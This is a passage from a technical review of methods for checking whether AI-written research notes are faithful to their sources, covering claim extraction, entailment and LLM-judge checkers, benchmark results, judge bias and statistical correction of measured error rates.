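The instructions for splitting sentences into claims also matter. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim make one assertion, that the claims together cover the sentence and keep every named entity, and that no claim repeat another. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds that claims must preserve any relation of cause, time, comparison, condition or attribution. Developers often use a cheap model for the splitting. *MaxIM* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to split text and replace pronouns, then a stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, to judge the claims in batches.

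Language models usually split text into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 passages about veterinary medicine, including five slight changes of meaning. Errors are more common when models split harder texts into a rigid format. Language-model judges found that 7% to 9% of the claims RefChecker extracted from long answers on subjects such as virology and business didn't follow from those answers. A developer can catch many such errors by checking whether the note entails each extracted claim and whether every sentence of the note yielded at least one claim.

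### Restoring what pronouns refer to

A claim such as "It opened in 1932" can't be judged alone because it doesn't identify what opened. In a step called decontextualisation, a model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense without the sentences around it. In *MiniCheck*, this step changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve the verdicts. Each claim and its document were usually about the same subject, so the checkers could infer what a pronoun meant. That inference is less reliable when the retrieved pages describe, for example, two dams with similar names.

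*From Articles to Premises* (2026) tests whether a rewritten sentence entails the original. The rewrite "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics" entails the original "The rate doubled in 2016", so it passes. But it would also pass if the rewriting model had invented the Bureau's role, because adding detail to a sentence rarely stops it from entailing the shorter one. Each added word therefore needs its own source.

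That source should be the note or the question, never the retrieved pages. Suppose a note mentions "the Arden dam" but the pages describe an upper and a lower one. A model with access to the pages may fill in the right dam, and the checker then approves a claim that the note doesn't make.

### Finding the relevant passages

If the saved pages fit in the checker's context window, supplying all of them is safest. Otherwise the software has to pick passages for each claim, and a poor choice can make a faithful note look unfaithful.

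Many checkers require a single document to support the whole claim. *MiniCheck*, for example, scores the claim against each document separately and keeps the highest score. This wrongly rejects a claim when one page names the firm that built a dam, another names the firm's owner, and the note correctly combines them. The remedy is to recheck failed claims against the best passages from different pages, joined together. Keeping only the highest score also hides disagreement, since a claim that one page supports passes even if another contradicts it.

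Evidence can be scattered within one document as well. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary reports that experts reject the airlines' excuse that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. In the interview, the expert says "Weather, I understand" and objects only to labour. A checker has to combine several lines of dialogue to find that the summary is wrong about weather.

Splitting a claim also changes what evidence each part needs. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had people mark the evidence for each one. Splitting improved the verdicts when each small claim came with its own evidence, but it didn't help, and often hurt, when all of them came with the same block of evidence. Abstaining on a small claim harmed the final verdict less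 than a confident mistake did, which is a good reason to allow the verdict "can't tell".

The hardest passages to find are those that limit a claim. A search for text similar to "Relapse fell from 31% to 22%" will find the sentence with those percentages, but may miss the next one, which restricts the result to certain patients. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim when read alone but no longer does once the missing context or conditions are added. It doesn't offer a way to find such context. Including the neighbouring sentences helps, as does searching the page separately for limits and exceptions to the claim.

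### Entailment and question-answering checks

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple way to use entailment models, which estimate the probability that one text entails another. These models were trained mainly on pairs of single sentences and did badly with whole documents. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

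SummaC compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. These are its entailment scores for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

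The basic version keeps the highest score in each column and averages them. If dᵢ is a source sentence, sⱼ a sentence of the note, E the entailment score and N the number of sentences in the note, then

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(dᵢ, sⱼ)

Here the average is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence it would be 0.985. The column scores are more useful than the average because they show which sentence failed. The rule can wrongly give a low score to a statement that depends on two source sentences, since neither may entail it alone. A second version of SummaC uses the whole distribution of scores in each column, which makes it less sensitive to a single mistaken high score.

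In question-answering checks, a model writes questions, answers them once from the source and once from the summary, and compares the answers. Laban and colleagues explain that questions written from the summary, as in a method called FEQA, test its precision, while questions written from the source test its recall. QuestEval uses both. Each check requires several models, and a badly worded question can spoil the result. A later version, QAFactEval, cost nearly eight times as much to run as the best MiniCheck model and was less accurate on the same test. Completeness checks still use the idea of asking questions from the source.

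### Small trained checkers and decision models

MiniCheck replaced the sentence-by-sentence comparison with a small model trained to judge a claim against a longer passage. To create difficult training examples, the researchers had GPT-4 write, for each fact, two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another with one left out. The first document supported the claim and the second usually didn't, so the small model had to learn to combine evidence. The trained model scores each claim from 0 to 1, and a claim passes if it scores above 0.5.

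Later checkers also give explanations. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write a short rationale before its verdict. It reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 57.5% for the same model trained to give only the verdict. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The model that wrote rationales still sometimes accepted a claim because the claim reused the document's words. *InFi-Check* (2026) trains a checker on claims that are linked to their source sentences and labelled by type of error.

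In 2026, several companies released decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. By mid-November, five such models (Nimble, Clef, Decider, Jev and d1-ultra) held the top five places on the public leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported.

Hobbs and Hinson's system combines two decision models with a slower general model. The general model runs unless both decision models rate the claim as supported with high confidence, and the system counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. The decision models handled 20% of the benchmark's claims without the general model, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct.

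### Detectors that mark unsupported words

Kovács and colleagues trained two kinds of detector that show which words in a sentence are wrong, which a verdict on the whole sentence doesn't. One labels every token in the text as supported or unsupported and joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a passage. The other is a language model with 2 billion parameters that copies out each unsupported passage and names the type of error, such as a wrong number, date, name or relation. Software then finds the copied words in the text.

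The detector's training data was made from correct answers. A language model proposed a small change to each answer and software applied it, so the exact position of the error was known without anyone having to mark it. The detector does better on these errors than on real ones. Its F1, which measures how well the passages it marks overlap with the true errors, was 0.82 on altered answers about Wikipedia pages but 0.57 on RAGTruth, where people had marked errors in ordinary model output.

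These detectors are useful for finding one wrong detail in a mostly correct sentence. They are a poor choice for finding a condition that was left out, because the sentence may have no wrong word to mark.

### Language-model judges

A general language model can judge whether evidence supports a claim if its prompt includes the claim, the evidence and the rules for judging. It can handle longer passages and subtler instructions than most small checkers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) told GPT-6 Astra to use only the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, wrong about a number or time, too broad or embellished. The model returned just one of two labels.

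On a test of 495 claims, Astra and the decision model Jev had nearly equal balanced accuracy, but Jev wrongly accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and Astra $8.93. A combined system, which kept Jev's verdict when Jev was confident and sent the other claims to Astra, cost $2.92 per 1,000. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so the saving came from using Astra less often, not from using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to send.

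Specific questions can direct a judge to errors it may miss when asked only whether the documents support a statement. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes, for instance, questions about whether a summary presents uncertain or conditional information as definite and whether it adds a causal link that the source lacks. The first of these questions is worth asking about every finding in a condensed note.

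### Totalling the results

Once each claim has been marked as supported or unsupported, one common way to score the note is to take the average, which is the share of claims that are supported. Another is to take the minimum, which is zero if any claim is unsupported. A note with nine supported claims and one invented claim scores 90% by the average and zero by the minimum.

People who label a whole summary tend to judge it by its average sentence, even when they are supposed to call it unfaithful if any sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models score each sentence of summaries that already had one overall human label. On two of the four datasets, the average sentence score matched the human labels better than the lowest score for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of them. A reviewer then reread sentences that all five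 models had rejected in summaries labelled faithful, and judged 24 of the 27 from the HaluEval dataset to be unfaithful.

It is best to report both the share of claims that are supported and the share of notes with no unsupported claims. The first shows how common errors are, and the second shows how often the main reasoning receives at least one. Abstentions need a separate count because counting them as supported or unsupported can change both figures.

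### The reverse check for completeness

All the methods so far start from what the note contains, so they can't find evidence that it leaves out. Asking a judge whether anything is missing doesn't work well either. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) removed, added or altered facts in clinical notes and tested whether judges scored the flawed version below the intact one. Across eight judge designs, the flawed version scored lower for 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

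Breaking the task into smaller questions helps. A model first lists the facts in the source, then checks whether the note contains each one. When Fox and colleagues ran these steps in separate calls, they flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Running the same steps in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, at about a tenth of the cost when each consultation had one note. Both methods missed most omissions, and both failed when the note repeated the fact elsewhere. Condensed notes are shorter and probably repeat fewer facts, but nobody appears to have run this test on them.

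For a condensed note, the check goes as follows:

1. A person or model reads the question and the saved pages, but not the note, and lists the evidence that the question requires.
2. Each item includes its conditions, dates and degree of certainty.
3. A checker treats the note as the source and tests whether it entails each item.
4. Recall is the share of items that pass.

Hiding the note during the first step matters because someone who has read it may list only what it contains. A written rule for what counts as required also matters. Two models that graded the importance of clinical details without written criteria barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18. A different pair of models that used written criteria reached 0.66.

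*OmitEHR* (2026) also judges importance and coverage separately. It picks the most important sentences in a patient's records, then grades each one as absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. The middle grade would be useful for a note that mentions a result but only implies the condition attached to it. Picking more sentences catches more omissions but gives reviewers more to read.

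*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) avoids searching the summary altogether. It changes one fact in the source and measures how this affects the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. In simplified form, the measure is

difference = log P(note | original source) − log P(note | altered source)

If the source restricts a result to some patients and the altered version extends it to all of them, a note that includes the restriction should be much less probable given the altered version than given the source. A difference near zero suggests that the note has lost the restriction. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used with GPT-6 Astra.

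### Exact tests for quotations, numbers, names and dates

Before any model checks the note, ordinary software can extract its quotations, numbers, names and dates and search for them in the saved pages.

| Item | Test | May wrongly flag | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Search for the exact words after standardising spaces and punctuation | A quotation with words left out openly | A quotation cut off before its condition |
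| Number | Convert to one format and search with its unit | Rounded or calculated figures | A correct number attached to the wrong thing |
| Name | Search for the full name, then known short forms | Translations and abbreviations | Two things with the same name |
| Date | Convert to one format and search | A date worked out from "last March" | The date of a different event |

A claim that fails a match should be checked more closely rather than rejected automatically. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a rule that compared numbers and could override other evidence. The rule decided 136 claims and rejected them all, but 107 were supported. It would have done less harm if it had only selected claims for a stronger judge to check.

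An exact match with the document is, by itself, weak evidence that a statement is correct. The year in "The Lower Arden dam opened in 1932" may appear on the page, but as the year the upper dam opened. Exact matching is most reliable for systems whose notes keep copied evidence in a separate field.

### Labelling deductions

Notes that continue the reasoning need more labels than "supported" and "unsupported". Five labels would separate acceptable deductions from made-up claims. The examples below refer to the invented trial.

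| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The page gives the same fact with the same conditions | The trial enrolled 212 adults. |
| Paraphrased | The wording differs, but the meaning and certainty don't | The researchers regard the result as provisional. |
| Validly inferred | The claim follows from the page by a step that the checker writes down | Among people who finished a first course, relapse fell by nine percentage points. |
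| Unsupported | The page neither supports nor rules out the claim | The treatment has approval in Europe. |
| Contradicted | The page rules out the claim | Relapse also fell among people who stopped early. |

For every inference, the checker should record the passages used, the step taken and any premise from outside the pages. Such premises can come from the question or general knowledge, but not from the earlier reasoning. By this standard, the carbon count for product 1 in the Search-o1 chemistry note would be a valid inference, and the count for product 3 would be valid only if stated with its condition. DeepHalluBench also accepts common knowledge and reasonable inference, but labeling them separately lets a developer count how often the notes depend on them.

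Software should redo any arithmetic. ThinknCheck was right on 52.2% of claims made from school mathematics problems, which is little better than guessing because half the claims were false.

Whether a claim is true needs a separate label from whether the source supports it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) judges both where each claim about a neighbourhood came from and whether it is correct. A model given a description with 79 restaurants wrote that there were "over 90", which contradicts the source. It also mentioned three metro stations, which is unsupported even if the stations exist, because the description didn't cover transport.

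### The trial note, step by step

The relevant part of the invented trial report has four sentences:

1. The trial enrolled 212 adults.
2. Relapse fell from 31% to 22%.
3. The fall occurred only among those who finished a first course.
4. The authors call the result preliminary.

The condensed note reads: "The trial had 212 adults. Relapse fell from 31% to 22%. It has approval in Europe." Each sentence makes one claim, so none needs splitting. "It" could grammatically refer to the trial, but the question is about the treatment, so the third claim becomes "The treatment has approval in Europe". The source is short enough for the checker to use all of it.

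The table shows plausible results. The SummaC figures are invented, and each is the highest entailment score from any source sentence.

| Check | 212 adults | Fall in relapse | European approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Number found | Both numbers found | "Europe" not found |
| SummaC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Word-marking detector | Nothing marked | Nothing marked | Whole claim marked |
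| Lenient judge | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Strict judge | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Label | Stated | Unsupported, condition lost | Unsupported |

SummaC misses the lost condition because source sentence 2, read alone, entails the claim. The restriction is in sentence 3, which the highest-score rule leaves out. The same model might well have rejected the claim if the trial report had put both facts in one sentence, so the verdict depends partly on how the source is divided into sentences.

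The lenient judge makes a similar mistake by stopping when it finds the percentages, instead of also looking for limits on the finding, as the strict judge has to.

Precision is again 2/3 with the lenient judge and 1/3 with the strict one. The note fails the minimum rule with both judges, but with the lenient judge it fails only because of the sentence about European approval. Without that sentence, the note's SummaC score would be 0.975 and the lenient judge would accept all of it, but the strict judge would still reject half.

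The reverse check catches the problem by looking for each of the report's four facts in the note. Recall is 2/4, as before. Even a lenient checker should find that the note never mentions a first course. But if whoever listed the facts had also overlooked the restriction, both checks would miss it.

### Choosing a method

The prices from do Rosario and Atef are for short inputs, which averaged 843 tokens for Astra. A full web page of 8,000 tokens would cost nearly ten times as much per claim, so it makes sense to judge all the claims about one page in a single call, as in MaxIM. At the short-input prices, checking a research run with 500 claims would cost about 2 cents with Jev and $4.47 with Astra. The MiniCheck, SummaC and QAFactEval figures below are computing costs from 2024.

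| Error | Suitable method | Main weakness | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation, number, name or date | Exact match, then a model for the failures | Passes correct details attached to the wrong thing | Almost nothing for the match |
| Invented statement | Small trained checker or decision model | May accept a claim that reuses the source's words | About $0.02 for MiniCheck, $0.05 for Jev |
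| Unsupported sentence in a long note | SummaC's separate sentence scores | Ignores conditions in other sentences | About $0.07 |
| One wrong detail in a correct sentence | Word-marking detector | Has nothing to mark when a condition is lost | Computing time for a small model |
| Lost condition, added certainty or faulty deduction | Language-model judge with the full page and specific questions | Slow and expensive on long pages | $8.93 for Astra, $2.92 combined with Jev |
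| Statement that combines several pages | Language-model judge with the passages joined | Fails if the search missed a passage | As above, rising with length |
| Missing evidence | List of required items, each tested against the note | Depends on a complete list | About $9 per 1,000 items with Astra, plus the cost of the list |
| Different answers from source and note | Question-answering check | Finds only what the questions cover | About $0.14 for QAFactEval |

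## How far can the automatic checkers be trusted?

Automatic checkers make mistakes, so a count of unsupported claims depends partly on which checker produced it. To test a checker, researchers ask people to label claims as supported or unsupported, run the checker on the same claims and compare the verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

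Plain accuracy can mislead because most claims are usually supported. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, people judged 501 of 558 items to be supported. A checker that accepted everything would be right about 90% of the time without finding any errors, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

AggreFact-CNN is one of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims. In mid-November 2026, Nimble had the best average balanced accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, at 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report the same figure for the system they sell, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. The top five models score within about one point of each other, so their order means little.

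The average hides large differences between kinds of text. These are some of the results for Hobbs and Hinson's system:

| Dataset | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 57.9% | 95.0% | 76.5% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 59.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| RAGTruth (answers from supplied text) | 90.8% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
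| REVEAL (steps of reasoning) | 85.3% | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 92.7% | 71.2% | 81.9% |
| Average of all 11 | 77.2% | 81.9% | 79.5% |

On average, the system misses nearly a quarter of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 18% of the supported ones. One of its decision models, used alone, wrongly flags only 11% of the supported claims but misses a third of the unsupported ones. The labels are public, so they may have been in the training data of any of these models.

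Checkers with nearly the same score can make very different mistakes, as Jev and GPT-6 Astra did in the earlier comparison. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested several checkers on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, 35% of which contained unsupported or contradictory content. The last column gives the error rate a developer would report by simply counting each checker's flags.

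| Checker | Faulty responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 26% |
| Jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 52% |

The checkers are equally accurate by the usual measure, but the apparent error rate from one is twice that from another. Jev comes closest to the true rate of 35% only because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out on this dataset. Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities decision models return with their verdicts are overconfident and only moderately useful for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, so they don't solve the problem.

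### FaithBench: summaries that divide the checkers

Large test sets include many easy cases. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for hard ones among summaries by ten language models from Vectara's leaderboard. They ran five checkers on the summaries and kept articles for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed articles with confusing or noisy text, which left 66 articles and 660 summaries. A later version has 75 articles and 750 summaries.

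People then marked every doubtful passage with one of three labels:

- **Questionable:** readers could reasonably disagree about whether the source supports it.
- **Benign:** the source clearly doesn't contain it, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept it.
- **Unwanted:** it contradicts the source, or it is neither in the source, nor inferable from it, nor true.

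Each summary gets the worst label given to any passage in it, or "consistent" if no passage is labelled. Annotators found the middle labels, benign and questionable, hard to apply. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance, was 0.75 when Bao and colleagues counted only consistent and unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.58 when they treated benign summaries as consistent and kept questionable ones as a separate class. Most of the annotators were specialists in this kind of error, and these figures describe their labels after they had discussed their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

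The 12 checkers that Bao and colleagues tested had balanced accuracies of 45% to 58%, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. Checkers in general may still do better than chance, because these articles were chosen for disagreement among five checkers. If two checkers disagree on every item, one of them is wrong each time, so their balanced accuracies must average exactly 50%. Choosing articles this way pushes the five checkers' scores towards that level. But three versions of MiniCheck, which played no part in the selection, scored only 51% to 55%, so the summaries seem to be hard for other checkers too.

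### FaithJudge: showing the judge labelled examples

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which gives a language-model judge human-labelled examples before it judges a summary. The examples are the nine other summaries of the same article, with the passages that people marked, their labels and the related parts of the source. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. These figures leave out summaries labelled benign or questionable. When both were included and counted as errors, the score was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the same judge without examples.

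The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, where the articles weren't chosen for their difficulty. Balanced accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Adding examples mainly made the judge better at catching errors, though its specificity fell slightly.

FaithJudge requires human labels for other summaries of the same document. A research system retrieves new pages for every question, and nobody will have labelled notes on those pages, so the method can't check live searches. It suits a fixed test set. A developer could save 50 pages, have people label several notes on each, and use those labels to judge the notes from every new prompt or model.

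### How often people and models agree about support

The largest comparison of human and automatic verdicts on cited text comes from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. They chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 sentences (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*).

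Cohen's kappa allows for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The assessors and GPT-4o would agree on about 34% of sentences by chance, given how often they used each label. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33. This is well below the 0.62 that Hirsch and colleagues found for their check of AI-Q.

On another 4,165 sentences, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%, a kappa of about 0.57. The topics were different, but part of the rise probably came from assessors deferring to GPT-4o's label.

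Human labels aren't always better than GPT-4o's. Thakur and colleagues had another person rejudge 537 sentences on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. For sentences from the first group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assessors had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage. One found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Others seemed to accept a sentence because they knew it was true. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a long sentence, or labeled a sentence partially supported when it merely shared a theme with the passage.

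Automatic judges are better at ranking systems than at judging single sentences, because many individual mistakes average out. In the 2025 track, GPT-OSS 120B ranked the competing systems in roughly the same order as the assessors did. But the scores in Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, show that it scored nearly every system higher than the assessors did. For one system's citations, the assessors gave 0.41 out of 1 and GPT-OSS gave 0.68. An automatic judge can therefore help a developer choose between two prompts, but its estimate of how often either one fails may be far off. TREC set up a separate test of automatic judges in 2026, with submissions due in October.

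### Why condensed notes are harder to check

The documents in these tests are much shorter than many web pages. Half of FaithBench's articles have between 106 and 380 words. On LLM-AggreFact, Hobbs and Hinson's system had a balanced accuracy of 81.0% for documents under 200 words, 80.2% for 200 to 399 words, 75.8% for 400 to 799 and 77.4% for 800 or more. The mix of datasets differs between these groups, so length may not explain the whole decline. None of the tests uses documents close to the 95,000 tokens that the page-reading tool in *CORE* accepts.

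A condensed note may also combine several pages. TREC's rules let a sentence cite up to 20 passages, but the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first one. Thakur and colleagues tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once and had the impression it did worse, but published no figures. There appears to be no separate measurement for condensed notes.

Checkers have been tested more on deductions, though in a different way. The leading checkers score about 90% on REVEAL, where they judge whether a document supports each step, not whether the step follows from earlier ones. When Liu and colleagues tested for contradictions within a text or chain of reasoning, balanced accuracy was 77% for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Jev. Jev missed 81% of the contradictions in one of the two datasets, which consists of step-by-step reasoning. Neither test measures how often a checker would accept sound deductions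 in a note, such as the nine-point fall in relapse, and reject unsound ones.

Some wording specific to search notes makes claims about the retrieved pages as a group. For example, "Several recent sources agree" describes how many pages there are and how they relate. "No helpful information found" covers everything on the pages, so no single passage can support it, and a checker that looks for one may flag an accurate note. No one appears to have published a measurement of this problem.

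#### When the judge already believes the claim

The model that checks a note may have learned the same facts in training as the model that wrote it. If the writing model adds a fact from its training, the checking model may accept it without finding it in the retrieved document.

FaithJudge's results offer some indirect evidence. It accepted 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted content (19%), but 50 of 84 (60%) whose worst content was benign, meaning missing from the source but consistent with general knowledge or logic. The judge was about three times as likely to accept a summary when the added content was plausible or true. People also found benign content hard to classify, so shared memory may not be the only reason for the difference.

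Researchers have more often studied whether judges prefer text by their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own model's medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers studies with more mixed results. In one, judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In another, judges preferred their own model's text when the prompt was about style, but not when it was about facts in retrieved text. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges may also favour models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another company may not remove the bias.

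Self-preference seems weaker when the task is to find unsupported content. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* had three models judge 511 responses by each of the three, using labelled examples:

| Judge | Errors found in Gemini 2.0 Flash | Errors found in o3-mini | Errors found in Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 29 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 64 | 105 |
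| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 94 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first, but the labelled examples may have reduced any bias. The counts also don't show whether a judge missed the errors it would have made itself. In Thakur and colleagues' 537 disputed cases, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors, so even models from different companies can share a way of judging.

A direct test could pair the "empty" pages from the earlier protocol with notes that still contain the missing fact, and count how often each checker accepts that fact. Comparing judges from the same model family as the model that wrote the notes with judges from other families would show whether a shared family affects how often they accept it.

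### Correcting a measured error rate

If a developer knows how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct its count. The checker flags some of the unsupported claims and, by mistake, some of the supported ones:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

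Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way.

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of claims. The estimated true rate of unsupported claims is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 claims, about 93 would be unsupported. The checker would catch about 75 of them, miss 18 or 19, and wrongly flag about 45 supported claims.

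The estimate changes greatly with the specificity. Here the flagged rate stays at 12% and the sensitivity at 0.80:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | Wrong flags per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 12.8% | 103 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 9.3% | 75 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 2.9% | 23 | 97 |
| 0.88 | 0% | 0 | 120 |

Lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds. Below 0.88, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one input must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less when errors are rare. With a specificity of 0.95, raising the sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the estimate only from 10.8% to 8.2%.

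A developer therefore can't take these rates from a benchmark. On LLM-AggreFact, the specificity of Hobbs and Hinson's system ranges from 0.60 to 0.96 across datasets. The benchmark average of 0.82 would give a negative estimate in the example above.

The checker's error rates can also change with the model that wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to the same biology questions. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error about elevenfold. In one of the subjects tested, using the same correction for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A developer who compares two condensing models should measure the checker's error rates on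 each model's notes.

### How many claims people need to label

The correction requires people to label a sample of claims from the developer's own system. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled items narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 10 points wide. With the figures used here, a sample of 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims would give an estimated rate of 9.3%, plus or minus about 5 points, even if the checker had judged an unlimited number of other claims. True rates of 4% and 14% would both be plausible.

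To plan a more precise sample, suppose the developer wants the true rate to within 3 points and expects it to be about 9.3%. If the claims were unrelated, the number to label would be

1.96² × 0.093 × 0.907 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 360

But claims in the same note are related. If the model misreads a page, several claims may be wrong together, so five claims from one note tell the developer less than five claims from different notes. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by a design effect:

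design effect = 1 + (claims labelled per note − 1) × r

The correlation r is 0 if one claim's verdict doesn't help predict the others in the note, and 1 if they always share a verdict. With five claims per note and an assumed r of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The developer then needs about 650 claims from 130 notes. Labelling two claims per note would reduce the total to about 430 claims but require 216 notes, which is more work if reading the pages takes most of the time. There appears to be no published value of r for condensed notes, so the developer has to estimate it from a pilot sample.

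The notes should be selected at random and include notes behind correct answers. Notes from the same research run may also share errors. Fiedler calculates margins of error by resampling at the unit that matches the design of the evaluation. For condensed notes, this means repeatedly drawing whole notes or whole runs at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time. The interval is the middle 95% of those rates.

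Counting the errors in a random sample of this size gives the error rate without any checker. Using the sample only to correct the checker's overall count would give a slightly wider margin of error, about 3.3 points instead of 3. The correction becomes worthwhile on later batches, which need no new labels as long as the model, prompt and kinds of pages stay the same.

There is also a way to use the human labels and the checker together:

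estimate = unsupported rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

The method, called PPI++, raises the estimate if the sample happens to contain fewer flagged claims than usual. The weight λ depends on how closely the checker's verdicts follow the human ones and would be about 0.6 here. With a very large number of unlabelled claims, the method would need about 45% fewer human labels for the same margin of error. In Fiedler's simulations, it also performed better than the correction formula when the judge was poor.

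The people labelling the sample shouldn't see the checker's verdicts, because the TREC assessors may have deferred to GPT-4o's verdicts. At least two people should label part of the sample independently. If they often disagree about deductions or lost conditions, the labelling rules need revising before anyone uses the labels to correct a checker.

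## Which changes to the system reduce the errors?

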